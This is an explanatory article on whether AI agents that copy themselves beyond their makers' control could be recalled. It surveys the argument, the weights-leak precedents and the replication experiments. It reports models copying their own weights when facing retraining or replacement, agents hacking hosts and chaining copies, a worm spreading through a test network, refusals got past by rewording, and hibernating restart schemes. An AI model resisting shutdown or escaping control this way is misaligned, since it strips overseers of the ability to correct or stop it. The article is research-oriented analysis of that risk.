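# Is AI self-copying irreversible? The argument that escaped copies cannot be recalled

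## What the irreversibility argument claims

According to the irreversibility argument, nobody could shut down an AI system once it had copied itself onto computers that its makers do not control. Its proponents conclude that developers and governments must prevent the first such escape, because they would have no chance to manage it afterwards. Safety researchers have discussed versions of the argument since 2023, and it drew wide press coverage in 2026, after research teams built agents that copied themselves from machine to machine in test networks.

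### Weights, copies, agents and hosts

A large language model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 119 gigabytes. A model's weights become a running copy when a person or program loads them onto a computer with enough memory, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs), and the computer begins to produce output. That computer is called a host, whether its user rents it, borrows it or has broken into it. One file can supply any number of running copies, and stopping one does not stop the others.

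On its own, a running copy of a model only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a second piece of software, which researchers call scaffolding or a harness. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model outputs the action to take. The harness carries out that action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. The model and harness together make an agent. To copy itself, an agent has to get the weights onto a new host, install the software that runs them, copy its harness and instructions, and start everything.

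The maker of an AI agent can usually stop it without much trouble. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send requests to those servers through an API. The agent may run commands on a customer's laptop, but each decision comes from the company's machines, so the agent stops when the company cuts it off. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, acknowledges this about current systems in *All Compute Is Food*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He says a user can disable the API, or OpenAI can "pull the plug in the data center".

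Open-weight models, which anyone may download, never had such a switch. Alibaba cannot stop a copy of Qwen on a stranger's server. The server is also cheap to rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade study that Ladish co-wrote, puts the rent at $5–8 an hour for the two GPUs that the 119-gigabyte model needs. A smaller Qwen needs only one GPU, which rents for $1–2 an hour.

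### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can place working copies on hosts that its makers do not control.
2. Those copies can keep themselves running, and multiply, without human help.
3. No single switch reaches all of them.
4. Removing them one by one is slower than their spread, or costs more than those in charge would accept.
5. So developers and governments must prevent the first escape.

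The premises can come true whether people release a self-copying agent on purpose or an agent starts copying on its own initiative, and Air and colleagues discuss both cases. An agent acting alone faces more obstacles, since a leading commercial model would have to get its weights out of the company, or recreate them, and then find hardware big enough to run on. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals who use AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. Police can arrest a human operator, though, and the operator may also have kept some means of stopping the copies.

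The premise that there is no single off switch is the easiest to believe, but alone it does little to show that an escape is irreversible. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, write of the self-spreading program they built that there is "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation". But three copies at three hosting companies also lack a common switch, and a phone call to each company is enough to remove them. Whether an escape is a nuisance or irreversible depends on the fourth premise, which is about rates and prices.

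Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes their agents needed to make a copy with the 10 days the median company takes to detect an intrusion. This comparison is of limited use because a population that doubled every hour would pass a trillion copies after 40 hours, far more than existing computers could hold. Something other than detection must therefore limit the spread long before the 10 days are up. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into. The 10-day figure also describes companies that do not yet know they have an intruder, so it is poor evidence of how fast defenders would work once they knew what they were looking for.

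### How the claim grew

The idea has a fairly precise starting point. In July 2023, as Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, recount, the non-profit now called METR, then ARC Evals, proposed a threat model that it named "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues, writing for the group, count a system as capable of this to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

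- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy fails and adopt another.

That list deliberately omits escaping from the developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Their worry was milder than the one later writers attached to the same ability. They wrote that once a system can proliferate outside human control, it is "much harder to bound the risks", because an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. This claim is about how well anyone can predict the damage, and it leaves open whether anyone could remove the copies. The agents the team tested, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude,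 managed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of surviving in the wild.

By 2024 the claim had become stronger. Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, wrote in the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that replication "with full adaptation in the wild is beyond the point of no return". Segerie gave a 60 per cent probability that such a system would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. The proposed mechanism was natural selection: if humans cannot kill the copies, those best at hiding, persisting and gathering resources will make up a growing share of the population, whatever goals the original had.

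In November of that year METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The 2023 list had included resources, copying and adaptation, but not evading shutdown. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of evaluations that let researchers test the parts of the ability separately: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. They found that the models of the day posed no credible threat but were improving rapidly.

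Company policies moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter protection. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" and the 2026 version dropped it from the triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

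The claims made in 2026 vary in strength. Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts replicating away from its original infrastructure there is "no single off switch". Ladish went further, saying in *The Guardian* that we are fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", as Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) made a weaker claim in an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They wrote that a model spreading across smart ovens and cheap television boxes would be "challenging to shut down" and might need days to double its numbers. The same month, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) listed AI agents breaking into systems and out of their own confinement as things that had already happened, but full escape as still hypothetical.

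### What exactly cannot be undone

People who call an escape irreversible may have any of four things in mind, and they come apart.

The first claim is that once enough strangers hold a set of weights, no court or company can make all of them delete the file. This is well supported, but it is already true of every popular open-weight model. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of transferring them itself. If an undeletable file were the point of no return, the world would have passed it years ago through public releases, with no escape involved.

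The claim that a population of running copies would persist is much stronger than the claim that a file would survive. It means that the number of running copies never falls to zero, whatever defenders do, because the copies gain new hosts at least as fast as they lose old ones. A file can survive on one forgotten disk, but a running population needs continuous electricity, memory and network access on machines that somebody else owns or sends bills for.

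Recall, in the sense of bringing the number of running copies to zero and keeping it there, might also be possible but too disruptive for anyone to accept. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ladish says that to stop an AI spread over a million computers, people might have to shut down the internet, which he calls "not impossible, but like pretty terrifying". Irreversibility of this kind depends on who would bear the disruption and what the copies are doing. A government that would never cut off a region's networks over some stolen processing time might well do it to stop an attack on hospitals. The copies most likely to survive are therefore the ones that do too little damage to justify the disruption of removing them.

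The last concern is harm that outlasts the copies. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, blackmail, help with designing bioweapons, and the training of more advanced successors. Ladish suggests that a few thousand rogue copies, working unobserved, could be enough to plan the takeover of an AI company. These are good reasons to prevent escapes, but they don't depend on the lack of an off switch or the slowness of removal. An escape that lasted one afternoon could do this kind of harm, and so could a system that never left its maker's servers.

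The fourth premise is about a population of copies that persists if removal is too slow, and a recall that is unaffordable if removal is too expensive. Often, its defenders can document only that a file cannot be deleted everywhere. Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* mixes these claims. It says that the model would already be "torrented and undeletable", meaning that people would be passing it around on file-sharing networks, and that stopping the internet would starve cities. It also says that the agent could "hibernate on local computers" and needs to survive in only one place to spread again, and that the cost of eradicating it would be "way too high". Long experience with files that could not be removed supports the remark about torrents, but the conclusion depends on the remarks about hibernation and cost, which are conjecture.

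If the model file is public, no recall is guaranteed to be final. Segerie points out that even if every cloud provider rebooted its machines, individuals could download the model and launch it again. But each relaunch starts with a handful of copies, on hosts that someone has to supply, and faces whatever defences ended the previous outbreak. It takes hold only if the copies multiply faster than defenders remove them.

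### What would refute each step

The argument assumes that an agent can place copies of itself elsewhere. For a model with private weights, this premise fails if the developer can keep the weights from leaving its systems. A transfer of a hundred gigabytes or more is visible, though Air and colleagues caution that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. The premise is unlikely to be refuted for open-weight models, since a person can place the copies. It is still unknown whether agents can take over hosts with ordinary protection. Each Palisade target had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive layers, and login details stored where an intruder could read them. If agents consistently failed against properly defended machines, the premise would hold only for hosts that somebody rents, hands over or neglects.

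A population of copies can sustain itself only if its reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it is lost, is above one. Segerie asks, for example, whether an agent can continuously earn the $1 an hour that its GPU costs. If it cannot, and if owners reclaim stolen machines as fast as the agent takes new ones, the copies die out without anyone having to recall them. Full escape is still hypothetical, so there is no measurement from the wild to show whether copies could sustain themselves.

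The claim that no single switch exists is false if the copies share a dependency. Any agent that uses a model through a company's API has one, as does any agent that relies on a single payment account. When Palisade tested Claude and GPT models, the models installed Qwen's weights on the new machine because they had no way to move their own, so Anthropic and OpenAI could still have switched off the models that did the hacking. The design that Guan and colleagues tested has a partial dependency, because infected devices too weak to run a model send their questions to infected machines with GPUs. Defenders who found and shut down those machines would cripple many copies at once. The household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe would run the model themselves, so they would offer no such target.

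A successful recall of a comparable population would refute the premise about removal, as would a count showing that suitable hosts are few and their owners reachable. The part about cost would be refuted if governments showed that they would pay. One version of the premise cannot be refuted because it is true by definition. Segerie defines full adaptation as including the ability to hide successfully and resist shutdown, so no experiment could show that a fully adapted system can be shut down. The substantive question is whether any system will reach that state against defenders who are also improving.

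The conclusion could be wrong even if all four premises are eventually true of some system, because a different system might escape first. Segerie concedes that early versions would likely be "very dumb and could be stopped". If so, the first escape is recoverable, and a rule against it needs another justification, such as uncertainty about which escape will be the first unrecoverable one. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that a permanent population of copies would be bad enough to justify the measures needed to prevent it. Computer crime already costs trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut calls it largely manageable. If someone accepts all four premises but expects escaped copies to be a nuisance on that scale, the argument gives them no reason to accept the conclusion.

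## Leaked weights and running agents

Segerie treats an escaped model as leaked data, saying it would be "torrented and undeletable." People have tried and failed for decades to remove files from the internet. The comparison holds for weights, but much less well for a running agent.

### Files and processes

A weights file can sit on an unplugged disk for years without maintenance, and a copy on a second disk protects against the failure of the first. But the file can't send a message or break into a server until someone loads it.

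Loading the file starts a process, which is a program that a machine is currently running. The process holds the weights in memory for as long as it runs, and it ends when the power fails, the owner wipes the machine or the rent goes unpaid. An agent also needs a network connection, and usually accounts and passwords that still work. A software update or a changed login can break it, and then someone or something has to repair it. Unlike a file, though, an agent that learns of a coming takedown can react, and might copy itself elsewhere first.

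Official documents on open-weight models deal mostly with the weights file rather than with running agents. "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Yet they leave loss of control out of their list of risks, since they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in that judgement, and Palisade's self-copying agents did run on open weights. Still, the position is coherent, because criminals can use a released file indefinitely without any copy having to survive on its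 own, and Tse and colleagues do list that danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats misuse as the irreversible risk, and the research it proposes includes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation.

### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

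The programmer Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn (2023), told The Verge what happened next. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces he already had and found the leaker's personal download link, which still fetched the files straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. He published the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service. Most storage companies charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can make a popular model expensive to give away, but this one charged nothing for downloads. He assumes that thousands of people used his copy.

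Meta then turned to copyright law. At Meta's request, Hugging Face removed copies in early March, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a notice about Presser's repository to the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network, nearly all of them copies that other users had made of Presser's. The repositories held a short script for downloading the weights, so removing them did not remove the weights themselves. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the model in a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". By November 2025 Presser's repository was back on GitHub.

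The notices did make the weights harder to find for people who relied on well-known sites, and they may have discouraged businesses from using them. In the notes to the download script, shawwn warned that anyone who built a paid service on LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. A company that sells access to a model has an address and a bank account and has to operate in public, so it is easier to pursue than a person who quietly keeps the file on a disk. It's hard to tell from this case what a determined owner could have achieved, because Meta had little reason to persist. After the leak it stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

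Getting good results from the leaked file took more skill than obtaining it. Early users concluded that LLaMA was poor. Presser traced the trouble to the default settings in Meta's own code, such as the lack of a penalty for repetition, and after changing them he judged the output close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3. Another user ran the largest version, which people thought needed eight data-centre GPUs, on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, at $1.50 an hour, by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. Within a week of the torrent, a programmer had released free software for running the models on home computers. The cost of using a leaked file can keep falling after the leak, and its owner cannot prevent this.

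The U.S. Senate letter mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took offline soon after its release because of false answers and rising costs. The shutdown stopped that running copy, but the LLaMA weights remained as available as before.

### Guns, voices and source code

Attempts to withdraw other kinds of published data have failed in much the same way. From 2012, Defense Distributed, an American non-profit, posted computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make gun parts and a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department asked it to remove them, saying that making them available abroad amounted to exporting weapons data without approval. Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times. Writing for a federal appeals court three years later, Judge Davis (2016) noted in *Defense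 Distributed v. United States Department of State* that the files were still on The Pirate Bay. Fortune (2018) reported that they had never gone out of circulation.

The appeals court nevertheless refused to let Defense Distributed publish more files while the case continued. Davis reasoned that anything it posted "would remain online essentially forever", so temporary permission would in effect be permanent. Although a ban could no longer contain the old files, it could still keep the unpublished ones from spreading. Like model weights, the gun files did nothing on their own. Somebody had to own a printer and make each pistol, and the pistols could injure the person who fired them.

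Even a quick withdrawal can fail to recall a model. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model, on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September after discovering that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended (Microsoft, 2025). By then, users had backed up the code and the weights, and they put both back online.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. The leak exposed the agent's harness but no model weights. According to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, it ran to 512,000 lines in a 59.8-megabyte file, and GitHub users soon mirrored it. GitHub at first processed takedowns against about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then withdrew most of them and kept its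 claim against one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The notices did not contain the leak. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* describes a rewrite called Claw-Code, which a notice aimed at exact copies may not cover.

In all these cases, people made the copies because they wanted them. Presser, for example, left a party at two in the morning to set up his mirror. Keeping the data afterwards cost its holders almost nothing. The leaks are therefore good evidence that a file survives when enough people want it. An agent that nobody wants would have to find and keep its own hosts, so the leaks are poor evidence about whether it would survive.

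### Between a file and an independent agent

Many possible escapes fall between a forgotten file and an agent that supports itself. A person may choose to run a copy, pay for the electricity and restart the model when it crashes. Even an incompetent model can then last as long as its owner stays interested. At least one developer has already set out to build and release self-replicating agents. To end such copies, authorities would have to deal with the people behind them, as they do with any other illegal service. That might be hopeless if thousands of people were running copies, but the cause would be human demand rather than the model's abilities.

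An agent can also move to a new host without copying any weights and download public ones there, as some of the Palisade agents did from Hugging Face. Air and colleagues had not suggested this to the agents, and saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6. Downloading saves the old host a large upload, but each new copy then depends on a public site when it is made. If Hugging Face removed the model, copies already running would keep running, but new copies would fail until the agent found another source. Other sources tend to exist, as Meta found when it tried to have its leaked LLaMA weights taken down.

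The smallest design for a self-copying agent includes no model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, stores each agent's personality and instructions in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The framework sends these files, along with the task at hand, to a model that a company usually runs on its own servers. To copy itself, the agent rents a small server, downloads OpenClaw, uploads its text files and starts the program. Models of early 2026 could already manage the technical steps. An agent that spreads this way is called a personality self-replicator, because it copies its character and aims but not the model. Black and colleagues had included the same design in RepliBench a year earlier, under the label "API only".

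A personality self-replicator can run on an ordinary server with no GPU, which some hosting companies provide for free. But it stops working if it loses access to a model, and the company that runs the model can close its account. The agent could then switch to another company, including one that serves open-weight models, and pay in cryptocurrency if a bank blocks its card. A block by one provider therefore stops the agent for good only while few models are capable enough to run it. In early 2026 only the most advanced models were, and that protection weakens as open-weight models improve.

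| Kind of copy | What sustains it | What cuts it off | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights file | A disk that nobody wipes | Deletion of every copy | Any copy that the search missed |
| Copy that people choose to run | Owners who supply hardware, power and repairs | Cost, boredom or legal action against the owners | The file, and other people's copies |
| Agent that carries its own weights | Hosts with GPUs, power and network access, and money or break-ins to obtain them | Losing hosts faster than it gains them | Weights on any disk that nobody has wiped |
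| Agent that re-downloads public weights | The same, plus a download site each time it makes a copy | Loss of its hosts; removing the download stops new copies only | The public weights, on other sites and private disks |
| Agent made of text files that calls a company's model | A small server, an account with a model provider, and a way to pay | Action by the model provider, hosting company or payment company | The text files, the public framework and other companies' models |

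### What it takes to move and hold a model

The size of a copy limits where it can be stored and run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 gigabytes. (The 119-gigabyte file for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen is close to this ratio.) A network link of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 gigabytes each second, so it transfers the model in 216 seconds, or under four minutes. A very large model, with 5 trillion parameters for example, takes up 5,000 gigabytes and needs about 11 hours on the same link. To run at normal speed, a model must also fit into the memory of accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the computing. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the larger model needs 63 of them just to hold its weights.

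| What the copy carries | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time over a slow home upload (10 Mbit/s) | 80 GB accelerators to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files only | 50 KB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.04 seconds | None |
| 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 6 hours | 1 |
| 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 2 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 5 TB | 11 hours | 46 days | 63 |

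Real transfers are often slower. Presser's script downloaded all four LLaMA models, 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes, about a third of the speed that the table's faster link allows. Transfer timeouts were also a common reason Palisade's agents failed after breaking in.

Even so, 11 hours is not much of an obstacle to an intruder who goes unnoticed for days. Finding 63 accelerators is much harder. At the rent that Air and colleagues give for a pair of data-centre GPUs, they would cost roughly $160–250 an hour, or $1.4–2.2 million a year, compared with $9,000–18,000 a year for the single GPU that a 27-billion-parameter model needs. They would also have to be close together and linked by very fast connections, because the parts of the model exchange data for every word it produces. Sixty-three hacked computers in different cities would therefore run it very poorly. Storing the model is much easier,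 since its 5 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate at present because it needs so many resources. The arithmetic supports his claim more for running the model than for moving it. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. These limits are disappearing for smaller models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a top consumer GPU can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and Air and colleagues point out that two of the Qwen models that copied themselves are smaller than that.

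### Which copies fit the argument

The irreversibility argument depends on copies that keep running without human help and that no single company can switch off. A stored file lasts but doesn't run, and copies that people maintain run only as long as people maintain them. Personality self-replicators spread most easily, but they need a company to keep answering their requests. An agent that carries its own weights fits the argument best, especially if it uses a small open-weight model, because it needs only one GPU and no provider can shut it off. A stolen 5-trillion-parameter model fits badly because few places have 63 linked accelerators to spare, and their owner is likely to notice that they are in use.

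So, at least among models of the same generation, the copies that would be hardest to round up are not the ones that could do the most damage. It is uncertain how long this will remain reassuring. Small models are improving quickly, and Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system could get around its own size through distillation (training a smaller model on its outputs), in which case the smaller model would be the one that spreads.

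Even after every running agent is gone, any surviving copy of the weights can restart a population. A person or a program has to load the file first. An agent could leave a small program on a compromised machine, set to wait a few months and then start the model. Segerie's hibernating agent would work roughly like this. While it waits, such a program uses almost no power and gives defenders little to detect. It fails if the owner wipes the machine or throws it away, and it still needs a GPU to run the model. Even so, defenders who had removed the last running copy would have to keep watching for restarts as long as a usable copy of the file existed, which for a public model means indefinitely.

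## What experiments have shown about AI self-copying

Since late 2024, research teams in China, Britain, Canada and the United States have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, and success rates have risen quickly. Most of this work concerns the first premise of the irreversibility argument, that an agent can place working copies on hosts its makers do not control. Three teams also let copies make further copies without human help. Nobody in those three experiments tried to remove the copies as they spread, so there is very little evidence on whether removal would fail.

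### Copying with access supplied

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had crossed what they called the self-replicating red line. A trial counted as a success if the agent produced a running copy of itself on a separate filesystem, though not necessarily on a separate computer. According to the forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90 per cent. Each model had only ten trials, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and from about 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen.

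These agents had no defences to get past. They already had access to the weights and to the place where the copy would go, so they only had to install and start a large language model, which hobbyists were doing by hand within weeks of the LLaMA leak. The Fudan result was still informative because no person helped and both models were weaker than the best of their time. Pan and colleagues later found that an even smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Air and colleagues point out that it, too, had direct access to the target.

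The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested five leading models on the component skills of self-copying separately. Its RepliBench suite, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The measure was lenient, since a task counted as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of single attempts has about an even chance of solving a task under this rule.

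Good scores on individual stages also don't guarantee that a model can complete them all in a row, which RepliBench didn't test. A model that succeeds at each of four independent stages half the time will complete all four in only about one run in sixteen. RepliBench's tasks did include persisting on a machine for a long time, which is closer to the premise that copies can keep themselves running than anything in the Fudan work. But a population's survival depends on the people trying to find and remove the copies as well as on each agent's skill. In a blog post about the suite, Black and colleagues argued for early testing because the harms of autonomous replication "may be especially difficult to reverse", though none of their tasks measured how hard those harms would be to reverse.

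### Breaking in as well as copying

By May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade had tested whether an AI agent could hack into another machine and copy itself there. Their basic test used two containers, which are sealed-off compartments that behave like separate machines. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a website that the team had deliberately made easy to break into. In a single prompt, the team named the target and told the agent to take it over and install a working copy of the model and harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests, even if it did nothing else.

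The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. The results below are for the first target and leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Weights it tried to install | Runs | Took control of target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
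| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs and GPT-5.1 produced none in 85, while GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 of 36 runs (33 per cent). Like the Claude models, they were installing Qwen's weights.

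The most quoted result, the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, reflects improvement at installing copies. Opus 4 had already taken control of the target in every run, and its failures came afterwards, in moving the weights or getting the copy working. Later versions had almost no room to improve at breaking in, because the targets were too easy. They may well have become better at getting past real defences, but these runs could not have measured that.

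Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15 per cent. The largest Qwen refused 77 of 124, which lowers its rate from 19 to 7 per cent. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get past Qwen's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so the higher figures, which exclude refusals, are the right ones for a criminal with an open-weight model. They are less appropriate for a commercial model, whose maker can strengthen the refusals and watch for attempts to get round them.

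Air and colleagues also say that the small Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33 per cent. This comparison is weak because the samples are small. With 48 and 36 runs, either model's underlying rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half.

The two models also had different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to move 119 gigabytes and do everything in one session, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own, much smaller file and could hand the installation to a second agent.

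The largest Qwen took control of the target in 30 runs but failed to start the second agent in half of them. Most failures after the break-in had mundane causes. Common ones were transfer timeouts and the agent's record of its own work growing longer than the model could read at once. Air and colleagues expect success rates to rise because they had not tuned the harness or trained any model for the task, and their expectation seems right for targets as weak as these.

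### Copies that make copies

A population of copies can keep spreading only if the copies can also copy themselves, so Air and colleagues tested whether they could. After each success in the containers, they saved the new machine as the agent had left it and launched the next round from there against a different target. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9 per cent of runs in the second round. In the third, it refused 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in 6 per cent of the rest. Because the team started each new round from a saved success, a failed run never ended the chain.

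In a stricter version, the agents did the relaunching themselves. The team rented four machines from three hosting companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent took over the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have continued.

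This is the best demonstration so far that an AI model can spread by itself, and it gives some support to the premise that copies can multiply without human help. But it was a single launch that completed one chain, so it does not establish how often such a chain would succeed. If each hop succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as the model did in the containers, about one launch in 27 would complete all three hops. A failed attempt does not destroy the agent that made it, though, so an agent that can keep trying unnoticed may still spread despite a low success rate.

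The researchers also gave the chain help that an escaped agent would lack. They paid for every machine, made sure each had a suitable GPU, and set up each one to find the next under the same name. They did not test whether the agent could find such machines on the open internet.

### Copying without instructions

The Palisade agents copied themselves because a prompt told them to. Whether a model would try it unasked is a separate question that matters mainly for scenarios where an AI system starts an escape on its own.

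Air and colleagues review several experiments on AI self-copying. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by shared software, and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it a chance to copy its weights out, it took the chance in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

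All three teams built situations in which copying was an obvious response. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its own evaluations up to 2025, even though the success rate on its tests of that ability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. These results suggest that some models will copy themselves under the right pressure, but nobody has good evidence on how often such pressure arises in ordinary use.

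These experiments also don't show whether escaped copies can be recalled. A Kubernetes cluster, for example, has a central controller, so whoever runs the cluster can stop every copy inside it.

### A week inside a test network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published the longest test of unattended spread among these experiments. In each of 15 runs, they released their worm into an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days. The machines were a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, each with weaknesses common in company networks.

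Guan and colleagues report that, on average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Some of these hosts held no model weights, since the weaker machines relied on captured GPUs. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Earlier evaluations had suggested that models small enough for a single GPU were too weak to copy themselves. These models repeat attacks that have already failed, lose track of which machine they are connected to and write code with syntax errors. Guan and colleagues argue that the small models mostly lacked information, and they built a harness that supplied the relevant technical facts as the agent needed them. If they are right, tests that use a plain harness, including the Palisade tests, will underestimate what small models can do.

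The worm also used published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. This is indirect evidence that the worm could return through another hole after owners clean a machine and close the one it first used. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen, because nobody was cleaning machines during the runs.

An outside assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), considers the study stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. The researchers had not given the worm a way to hide or told it to, and they had made the network vulnerable on purpose. The assessment adds that dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching would still interrupt the spread. Even without these measures, the worm had failed to copy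 itself to more than a third of the machines after a week.

In the study, copies multiplied over several generations and kept themselves supplied with computing power for days. This is stronger evidence of self-sufficiency than the Palisade chain provided, but no one tried to stop the copies.

### Cheap devices

All of these agents needed access to a proper GPU. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread without one across household electronics, which are far more numerous and watched by far fewer people. They tested parts of the problem separately.

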